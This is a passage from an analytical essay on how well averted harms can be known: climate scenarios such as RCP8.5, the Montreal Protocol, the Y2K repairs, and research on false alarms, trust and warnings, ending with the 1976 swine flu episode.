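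The NASA scientist James Hansen published three scenarios in 1988 and called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics have often cited it as a failure. But the forcing in Scenario B also rose 27% faster than the best estimate of the actual rise. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the physics in Hansen's model produced roughly a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. On these figures, wrong assumptions about emissions explain a little over half of the error.

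Hansen's main mistakes about emissions concerned methane and halocarbons, a family of gases that includes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Governments had begun to restrict CFCs to protect the ozone layer, so part of the error in his climate projection probably came from people heeding warnings about ozone.

Mitchell's projection had the opposite fault. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans absorbing heat, which probably made the warming per unit of forcing too high. These early projections also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature, the second-best result of all, but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing, so an audience that judged him only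 on the outcome would have trusted him too much.

The second test works badly if forcing stops rising, because the oceans go on warming for years afterwards. Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing is roughly constant after 2000, failed it, even though Scenario B came from the same model and passed. Correcting for emissions raised the number of passes but not the average score, which was 0.69 on both tests. One reason may be that uncertainty in estimates of past forcing makes the second test easier to pass. One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, directs the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but the team published its code so that others could check it.

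Even so, this is a much better record than the epidemic modellers had in 2020. It justifies trusting climate modellers on how much warming would follow from given emissions, at least for the global average temperature, but not trusting anyone's estimate of what emissions would be if governments did nothing.

### What RCP8.5 assumed

Most of the recent argument about climate alarmism has concerned one such estimate, a scenario called RCP8.5. As Schmidt recounts in RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the IPCC wanted scenarios that spanned what researchers had already published. The scenario teams chose four pathways, the highest of them RCP8.5, that covered 99% of the published range, and left the detailed social and economic assumptions for later.

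The climate scenario RCP8.5 is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumed no climate policy, high population growth and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that this would warm the planet to 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, the scenario's designers meant it to be at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

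That does not mean it had a 10% chance of happening. A count of published scenarios is a poor guide to probability because researchers publish scenarios for many reasons, including to explore extremes, and often borrow assumptions from one another.

Many researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The phrase can mean one possible future without climate policy, which is all that its designers claimed RCP8.5 to be. But readers can easily take it to mean the most likely future without such policy, or even the one the world was already heading for. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues that the label was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome".

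Some senior scientists disagreed. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the description of RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). If they meant only that RCP8.5 was one path without climate policies, their statement was true but would have misled many readers.

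### The critics and the defenders

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that a fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely". Three years later Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Ritchie and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made the broader charge that climate researchers had misused scenarios for more than a decade.

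Pielke and Ritchie also objected to the common practice of estimating the benefits of climate policy by subtracting the damage under a lower pathway from the damage under RCP8.5. The two pathways can differ in population, wealth and technology as well as in policy, so the subtraction credits policy with differences it did not cause. This is like crediting a lockdown with preventing deaths that people would have avoided through their own caution. Revkin's *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History* quotes the energy analyst Michael Liebreich, who accuses the official US climate assessments of making this comparison.

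Defenders of RCP8.5 have good reasons to keep a very high scenario. Some risks appear only at high levels of warming, and anyone designing a sea wall needs to know about them even if they are unlikely. Warming may also release carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so moderate emissions could lead to more forcing than the scenario designers expected. These reasons justify studying RCP8.5 as an unlikely danger, but not treating it as the expected result of doing nothing.

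Other defenders argued that RCP8.5 still matched the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. This is weaker evidence, because the pathways started close together and separated gradually. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Then their growth slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

### Whether policy made RCP8.5 unlikely

In April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for the next round of climate modelling lowered the top of their emissions range. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They attribute this to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. Their new High scenario leads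 to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C.

They also dropped the most optimistic scenarios. Even in the lowest of the new scenarios, warming peaks at about 1.7°C, so the world can no longer stay below 1.5°C throughout. Van Vuuren estimates that the current course leads to 2.5°C to 3°C of warming.

The words "have become" matter for judging the people who warned about RCP8.5. If climate policy made it implausible, some of the difference between 4.3°C and the present course is averted harm, but if it was implausible all along, a forecast based on it was a false alarm. Chris Smith, another of the scientists who designed the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Liebreich thinks it was implausible from the moment researchers developed it, and he calls the suggestion that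 it is "no longer" plausible a "fig-leaf". Pielke also denies that cheap renewables or climate policy made RCP8.5 implausible.

A rough calculation supports Smith to some extent. In the decade before researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, world coal use grew by nearly 50%, or about 4% a year. The scenario's fivefold increase over ninety years requires growth of only 1.8% a year, less than half that rate. The critics can fairly reply that one decade is a poor guide to the next nine, especially for a fuel that gets harder to mine and has competitors.

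Van Vuuren and Smith do not contradict each other, because a future can be plausible and still unlikely, which is the most reasonable description of RCP8.5 in 2011. Later events made it even less likely, but nobody can say how much of that change came from climate warnings. RealClimate lists fracking among the developments that scenario designers had not foreseen, and American companies did not drill for cheap gas to protect the climate. Solar panels are harder to classify, because governments had several reasons for the subsidies that helped make them cheap.

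An estimate of the warming prevented by climate policy would be fairer if it started from the middle of the no-policy scenarios published by 2011 rather than from RCP8.5, which was higher than about nine in ten of them. Starting from RCP8.5's 4.3°C would credit policy with the whole difference between that and the current course, 1.3°C to 1.8°C, which is almost certainly too much. Even the fairer estimate would depend on what the researchers assumed about coal, and on how much of the later fall in energy prices would have happened without policy.

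### The reaction to the new scenarios

President Trump welcomed the change on 16 May 2026 with "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and wrote that the United Nations' top climate committee had just admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not own the scenarios. A separate modelling project designs them, and the IPCC reviews the research that uses them. RealClimate adds that scientists replace the scenarios for every new round of modelling and had planned this replacement for years.

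Trump was wrong about who had said what, and a scenario that assumes no climate policy isn't wrong merely because countries adopted some. His administration had made a better criticism a year earlier. In an executive order of May 2025, it complained that government agencies had used RCP8.5 misleadingly, although scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Many climate scientists who criticized the scenario had made the same complaint.

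Pielke went too far in the other direction when he wrote in April that the retired scenarios "describe impossible futures". Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of happening, so by calling SSP5-8.5 implausible they meant only that its chance is negligible. They also call plausibility a "subjective judgment" and acknowledge that the future might fall outside their range. They give no probabilities for the new scenarios because researchers disagree about the choices that the estimation methods depend on.

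This leaves the new High scenario open to the same misuse. Its designers wanted it to be "as high as plausible", and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the IAMC, the consortium of research teams that model emissions, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. On 22 September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called a new round of "forecasts" from climate scientists alarming in the *New York Times*. They linked the word "forecasts" to Hausfather's explainer about the new scenarios, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). The next day, Pielke objected in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that these were not forecasts and accused the two of smuggling RCP8.5 back in.

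Pielke is right that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and Hausfather warned against confusing the two in 2020. But the High scenario has about 1°C less warming than RCP8.5, so it is hardly RCP8.5 under a new name. The scenario designers could make people less likely to misuse the scenarios as forecasts by attaching even rough probabilities to them.

### The ozone layer

The evidence for averted harm is much stronger for the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs threatened it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine.

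A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom then bonds with the one the chlorine took, which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first only limited CFCs. They later strengthened it into a phase-out, and every country in the United Nations has joined.

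Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, estimated what the Montreal Protocol had prevented by simulating a "world avoided" in which governments never regulated CFCs and similar gases and production grew by 3% a year. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures, so ozone loss could change the stratosphere's climate, which could in turn speed up the loss.

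In this simulation, the world has 17% less ozone in 2020 than in 1980, and 67% less in 2065. The polar ozone holes last all year. In the 2050s the stratosphere above the tropics becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there falls almost to zero within about five years. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

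These numbers depend on a scenario, as projections based on RCP8.5 do. If production grew 3% a year, it would double about every 23 years and reach ten times its 1987 level by 2065. But production might have grown more slowly, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so the realistic alternative included some regulation.

But slower growth would mostly have delayed the damage. If production had grown by 3% a year from 1987, the total by 2020 would have equaled 55 years of output at the 1987 rate. If production had stayed at its 1987 level, it would have reached the same total in 2042. The same damage would have come somewhat later than that, because some of the gas breaks down in the meantime. The conclusion that continued production would have destroyed much more ozone therefore doesn't depend on an accurate forecast of the chemical industry's growth.

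Another weakness of the forecast for 2065 is that governments would very likely have acted before two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. The realistic alternative to an early treaty was a late one. Ozone loss would still have continued long after a late treaty stopped CFC production, because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. The 17% loss by 2020 is therefore a better measure of what the treaty achieved than the 67% loss by 2065, though even the 17% figure assumes that governments would have waited more than thirty years.

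The chemistry makes the comparison credible. As Newman and colleagues note, scientists have confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss with laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and models. They could do this without knowing how the public would react, because regulation does not change how chlorine atoms behave. Report 9, by contrast, relied on an assumption about how often people would see their friends when they were afraid.

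The response is also fairly easy to attribute to the warning, because companies and households had few other reasons to give up a cheap and useful gas. By contrast, they might have bought solar panels just to save money. Some of the credit belongs to the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which gave governments evidence of real damage instead of a projection. The early modellers had not predicted the hole, so their warning understated the damage in Antarctica. They deserve more credit for identifying the cause than for their numbers.

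### The millennium bug

People often cite the Y2K bug as an example of either a false alarm or a disaster that hard work prevented. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. The simplest repair was to find every date in a program and rewrite the code that used it. Companies and governments checked millions of lines of code this way and replaced equipment they could not repair.

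In September 1999, the economist John Quiggin argued in an Australian newspaper that the Y2K bug might never cause trouble. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports estimates that repairs cost A$12 billion in Australia and up to US$500 billion worldwide. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and had some useful side effects, but concludes that most of the money was wasted.

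In *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000), the economist Brian Arthur makes fun of how hard it is to judge such spending. In his parable, a German town fears that the year 1000 will bring rats, so it hires rat preventers. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they paid a fortune when there were no rats. Quiggin's answer, in effect, is to check whether rats appeared in a town that hired no preventers.

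Italy did little to prepare for Y2K, so its experience gives some indication of what would have happened without the warnings. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only their critical systems, and most foreign experts thought even that work inadequate. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries did almost nothing. None of these countries suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that had made no repairs.

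Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before the new year. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers had to handle the new dates early. The consultants Gartner expected 35% of failures to happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument is weaker than the one about Italy, because many organisations had already repaired the systems that met the new dates first. But some poorly prepared organisations also got through 1999 without trouble, which counts against the more extreme predictions.

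### The replies to Quiggin

Officials had several explanations for why unprepared countries had few problems. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the market research firm IDC blamed exaggeration of the bug for US$70 billion in unnecessary spending. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that the countries in IDC's comparison, such as Russia and Vietnam, depended much less on technology. That is a fair point about Vietnam, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that the bug should have been worst in countries that still relied on old mainframes.

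A better reply is that Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Many Italian firms ran the same software as American ones, so if an American supplier corrected a program and sent the new version to all its customers, an Italian firm could be safe without doing anything itself. Italy would then be a poor guide to what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a believer in the Y2K bug thinks each unprepared country had a 70% chance of serious failures, while a sceptic expected none. If the countries were independent, the believer would put the chance of no serious failures in ten countries at 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million, so that outcome would strongly favour the sceptic. But if the believer also thinks there was a 50% chance that foreign repairs protected all ten, the chance of that outcome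 is at least 50%, and it favours the sceptic by at most two to one. Adding more countries would not raise that limit, because the same repairs would have protected them too.

Quiggin has two answers to the claim that Italy could rely on repairs made elsewhere. First, the official account held that engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices, and no supplier in California could have done that for a factory in Milan. This is a strong argument against the predictions that lifts, power stations and other equipment with built-in chips would fail. Second, he asks why Australia did not rely on other people's repairs too, if Italy could do so safely.

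The second answer shows that Australia may have spent too much, but not that the bug was harmless, because somebody had to make the repairs before others could rely on them. Quiggin's evidence therefore counts more against the spending than against the original warning.

Late repairs weaken the comparison further. English-speaking governments pressed other countries to speed up their work in 1999, with modest success according to Quiggin, and Italy did repair some critical systems. A country that started late could concentrate on the most important systems and use methods that others had already worked out, so it may have gained most of the protection for a small part of the cost.

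Other organisations made repairs only after something broke. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them. The US government's Y2K council used this to explain why so few small businesses reported trouble. Quiggin replies that, if so, the small businesses had successfully followed the policy he favours, "fix on failure", which means waiting to see what breaks. Both can be right, because the surveys are good evidence that the bug was real and that firms could usually cope with it cheaply.

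This policy suits a payroll office better than an air traffic control centre. Quiggin makes an exception for the few systems that have to work continuously, so his disagreement with the repairers is mostly about how many such systems there were. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days. That one failure shows that important systems could fail around the date even after the repairs, but not how many would have failed without them.

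John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, made a much stronger claim. He said after the new year that if nobody had done any more work in the previous two years, "the world as we knew it would end". Italy's experience counts against this claim but does not refute it, because countries shared software. A more modest warning, that banks and government agencies with unrepaired systems would have had weeks of expensive trouble, is much harder to reject.

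Few people had a reason to find out what would have happened without the Y2K repairs. A manager who recommended waiting would have saved some money if all went well, but could have faced blame and perhaps a lawsuit if anything failed. A manager who repaired everything could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries. Australia's official account of the programme ran to 17 pages and contained no comparison of costs and benefits.

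In *Y2K*, Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. The people who did the repairs still consider them a success, and sceptics still point out that nobody has evaluated them properly.

### How well each counterfactual can be known

The table ranks these cases and the epidemics discussed earlier by how well anyone can know what would have happened without the response. The order is a matter of judgment, and the cases in the middle are close.

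| Rank | What would have happened | Best evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ozone loss without the Montreal Protocol | Chemistry confirmed in the laboratory and the atmosphere | Growth in CFC production, and when governments would have acted anyway |
| 2 | Ebola cases in Liberia without the isolation of patients | A model fitted to the actual epidemic | How far people changed their behaviour unprompted |
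| 3 | British Covid-19 deaths without a lockdown | Measured infection and death rates, and other countries | Voluntary caution |
| 4 | Emissions without climate policy | Older scenarios without climate policy | A century of technology and politics |
| 5 | Computer failures without any Y2K repairs | Countries and firms that did little | Shared software, and the lack of a proper evaluation |

Estimates of what would have happened are most reliable for ozone because they depend mostly on chemistry, and reasonable disagreement about human behaviour changes the date of the damage more than its direction. Estimates of the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions are nearly as reliable, since Hausfather and colleagues tested that relationship against decades of observations. Estimates of emissions without climate policy are much less reliable because they depend on human decisions,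 such as how much coal to burn, and we can't observe a world without climate policy for comparison.

The epidemics rank in between because modellers know a good deal about how a virus spreads and can compare countries, but people's own caution can change the result severalfold. Ebola ranks slightly higher than Covid-19 because the researchers had to account for only a few months in one country and one main measure, isolating patients.

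Y2K comes last even though it was the easiest of the five to investigate. An engineer could have copied an unrepaired system, set its clock forward to 1 January 2000 and recorded what broke. Many companies ran such tests to find out what to repair. If they had published the results for a random sample of systems, including how long each failure took to fix, the public could have estimated the harm before the new year and checked the repairers' claims afterwards.

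## Whether failed warnings cost forecasters their credibility

Published tests of unrepaired computers might have settled the argument over Y2K, but most audiences never get such tests. When they hear a warning and then see nothing happen, they have to decide whether to listen next time. This happens often, because even a forecaster who warns at the right times will usually look wrong.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 10 means an average loss of 1. More generally, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If a forecaster in this example issues warnings right at the 10% threshold, nothing will happen after nine warnings in ten.

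The forecaster could improve this record by warning less often. In a hypothetical year, the chance of disaster is 15% on 100 days and 60% on another 20. A precaution costs 1 unit and avoids a disaster that would cost 10. If the forecaster warns on all 120 days and everyone takes the precaution, they spend 120 units and avoid 27 disasters, for a net gain of 150. But 93 of the 120 warnings, or 78%, are false alarms. If the forecaster warns only on the 20 worst days, 40% of the warnings are false alarms, but the net gain falls to 100 because 15 disasters come without a warning.

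Frequent warnings are better in this example only if people keep heeding them. If the extra false alarms led more than a third of the audience to stop heeding warnings, the forecaster would do more good by not warning on the 15% days. The right policy therefore depends on how strongly false alarms discourage people from responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Tornado warnings

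Much of the field evidence comes from American tornado warnings. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. About three in four warnings are false alarms by this definition, close to the 78% in the example.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for a cry-wolf effect in casualty figures. They compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as each tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. If an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado there would be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

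These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons. In the Southeast, for example, many tornadoes are brief, which makes accurate warnings difficult, and many people live in mobile homes, which offer little protection. A statistical model may not fully separate these dangers from the effects of distrust.

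For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning, and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio over the previous three years. The researchers estimated that an extra ten percentage points of false alarms lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. If residents had been evenly split between sheltering and doing nothing, a 39% drop in the odds would leave about 38% of them sheltering.

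The residents hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. When asked to rate how common they were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false alarms. Their ratings also did not predict whether they took action. This result fits poorly with the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect, which is that people stop responding because they remember earlier false alarms.

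One reason may be that people do not share the Weather Service's definition of a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what the term meant, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few of them said that forecasters lied. Someone who saw a funnel cloud pass overhead without touching down might not consider the warning false.

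*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between the actual share of false alarms in a county and whether residents said they had acted on a tornado warning. It used four online surveys of about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states in 2016. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the true figure was about 88%. Those who guessed a higher percentage were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for every extra ten percentage points.

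### Why the tornado studies disagree

Chance alone does not easily explain the disagreement. A rough calculation from Trainor and colleagues' published figures suggests that a ten-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate lowered the odds of acting by between 7% and 28%. The same calculation for Lim and colleagues' surveys gives a range from 6% lower to 15% higher, which does not overlap with the first.

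But the first range is probably too narrow. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people from only 17 places, so there were at most 17 different false-alarm ratios to compare. Neighbours also experienced the same storm and heard the same sirens. In addition, the ratios included the year of the storm itself. If the latest warning was a false alarm, it raised the ratio, and residents may have stayed upstairs simply because that storm looked weak.

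Lim and colleagues covered far more counties, but the counties' false alarm rates differed little. For about 30% of respondents, every local tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. An increase in the false alarm rate from 85% to 95% may make no difference to people who would have noticed an increase from 40% to 50%. Lim and colleagues also didn't limit their questions about past tornadoes to the previous few weeks, so respondents had more time to forget or embellish what they had done.

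These results give some idea of whether the forecaster in the earlier example should hold back. Suppose 90% of people respond when 40% of warnings are false alarms. On Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, about 81% would still respond when 78% are false alarms, and the frequent warnings would do more good. On their estimate for sheltering, only about 59% would respond, and the two policies would be almost equally good. Lim and colleagues' results imply that the forecaster should certainly give the frequent warnings.

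Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from their casualty figures. They found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, so the Weather Service could not save lives by giving up detection for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Their results therefore provide no reason to warn less often, even though they found a strong cry-wolf effect. Better radar would be worth having whether or not that effect is strong, because it could reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes.

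### Trust in the forecaster

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. How accurate people thought the system was depended partly on the real record of warnings and tornadoes where they lived.

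This is some evidence that errors reduce forecasters' credibility, but it is unclear how much of the link comes from errors causing distrust. Someone who already dislikes the Weather Service may remember more of its mistakes. Trainor and colleagues also found that people who trusted local weather forecasters reported fewer false alarms, and warn that the two attitudes may influence each other.

People may also react to a false alarm with relief. Lim and colleagues asked respondents how they felt during a tornado warning and how they would feel if it turned out to be a false alarm. Relief and gratitude were well over a point higher on a five-point scale after a false alarm, while anger hardly changed. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence,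 but respondents' reasons for having ignored an actual warning are consistent with these answers. Nearly three times as many said they had not thought the storm was a threat as said they had not believed the alert.

### An experiment with icy roads

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who gets false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students managed road maintenance for an imaginary town over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and failing to salt before a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 20% or more.

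Most of the students also got advice from a computer program. It recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10% for some students and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but more freezing nights without a warning. The compliance score in the table compares students' decisions with those of students who had no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference on average, and a higher score means students followed it.

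| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

Trust was higher in groups with fewer false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But compliance was lowest in the group with the 40% threshold, which had the fewest false alarms and the most trust. The program in this group failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and on average its advice did not change what the students did. A forecaster who measured only trust would have chosen this threshold, even though following its advice every night would have cost about $1,138 a night on average, compared with $920 for the 20% threshold.

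PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the cry-wolf effect significant but moderate. The effect came mainly from the group with the most false alarms. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or costs.

Stating the probability of freezing, such as 25%, along with the advice to salt worked better. Among students whose program used the 20% threshold, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, although that difference could be due to chance. Stating the probability probably helped because students told of a 25% chance would expect most such nights to be mild, whereas a mild night after plain advice to salt makes the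 advice look mistaken.

The experiment tested only false-alarm rates from 53% to 68%, so it cannot show how people would react to a warning system that was almost always right. The students were also risking virtual money and a small cash prize rather than their lives. But because they were randomly assigned, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the tornado surveys.

An earlier experiment with the same task suggests that distrust can last. Joslyn and LeClerc doubled the errors in some of the forecasts. Students who saw the poor forecasts first later rated their trust in the good ones at 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 among students who saw the good ones first. A forecaster who starts badly may therefore need more than a run of accurate forecasts to regain trust.

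Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), tested whether probabilities still helped when forecasts kept changing. Their 489 students decided whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Students trusted and understood the forecasts most, and made the best decisions, when the updates gave a percentage chance of a tornado. They trusted colour codes least, and often thought a colour meant to show how likely the tornado was showed how violent it would be. Most students at their Seattle university have never experienced a tornado, so people in Oklahoma might respond differently.

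### Revised projections during Covid-19

Political opponents fought over Covid-19 projections, as they rarely do over frost forecasts. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, studied the effects in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. They varied who commented on the science and what that person said about its uncertainty, then measured trust in science and support for policies based on it.

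Criticism from Democratic politicians lowered trust more than criticism from Republicans did. One plausible explanation is that Democrats usually defended the scientists, so their criticism was more surprising. The result suggests that people's trust after a failed forecast depends partly on who points out the failure.

Emphasising the uncertainty of a projection lowered trust in some of Kreps and Kriner's experiments. Playing down the uncertainty raised support for policy at first, but that gain could shrink if the projection was later reversed, and trust in science could fall. Scientists who want immediate support therefore have a reason to sound certain, but they may lose support or trust when their projections change.

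These results seem to conflict with those of the icy-road experiments, where stating the uncertainty helped. But LeClerc and Joslyn gave students a probability they could use in the same decision on sixty nights. A reader told only that an epidemic projection is very uncertain has no such number to use, and sees only one epidemic. Together, the experiments give more support for stating a probability people can use than for emphasizing uncertainty in general.

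The economists Charlie Rafkin, Advik Shreekumar and Pierre-Luc Vautrey studied changes of official position in *When guidance changes* (2021). Gretton, Meyers and colleagues describe that study's design in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (2021). Some participants first read examples of President Trump playing down the coronavirus, while others read neutral statements about it. Everyone then read statements in which he acknowledged the danger.

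Participants who had seen the contradiction in Trump's statements found the government less credible. They also changed their own estimates of the death toll less after seeing the CDC's projections, so distrust of a politician reduced the influence of a public health agency's forecast. Rafkin and colleagues acknowledged, though, that participants might have been reacting to Trump's early complacency rather than to his change of position.

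Gretton and colleagues avoided that difficulty by attributing the messages to scientists and health officials and wording the consistent and inconsistent versions almost identically. In their first experiment, in October 2020, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about Covid-19 advice. For example, one group read that officials had recommended masks months earlier and still did, while the other read that officials had advised against masks but now recommended them.

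Reading about changes lowered ratings of health authorities' expertise by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, and of scientists' expertise by 0.44. Ratings of trustworthiness fell by 0.36 for scientists and 0.31 for health authorities, though the drop for health authorities could be due to chance. The effects on people's plans were less consistent. Canadians' intention to download a contact-tracing app fell from 3.16 to 2.41 on a five-point scale, but Americans' did not fall. Intention to get vaccinated did not fall in either group, but more than 80% already planned to get the vaccine, so a change among the doubtful would have been hard to detect.

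A second experiment, with 1,399 Americans, tested a remedy. Before reading about the changes, some participants read a short explanation that knowledge of the disease was still improving, that officials relied on the best evidence available, and what this would mean if the reader were in charge. Reading about the changes again damaged the officials' reputation and lowered people's intention to protect themselves, but these effects disappeared among those who had read the explanation. Forecasters can easily apply this by saying, when they first publish a number, that they expect to revise it and what would make them do so. But the experiment measured reactions within a single sitting, so the protection might not last through a year of revisions.

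### Swine flu in 1976

Experiments last an hour at most, while a real failed warning may have consequences for years. In early 1976, American doctors found a new swine flu virus among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom had died. Some experts thought it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

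The pandemic never came. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the government suspended it in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Vaccination cannot be the reason the virus didn't spread, because the outbreak at Fort Dix had ended months before anybody outside a trial was vaccinated. The warning was therefore a false alarm, without the usual uncertainty about whether the response had prevented a pandemic.

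Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, removed the CDC's director, David Sencer, and asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), accepted that officials had good reason to prepare. It criticised experts for being too confident when they had little evidence, and the government for deciding too much at once. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and decided in the autumn whether to use it. But nobody had set out in advance what evidence would change the plan.

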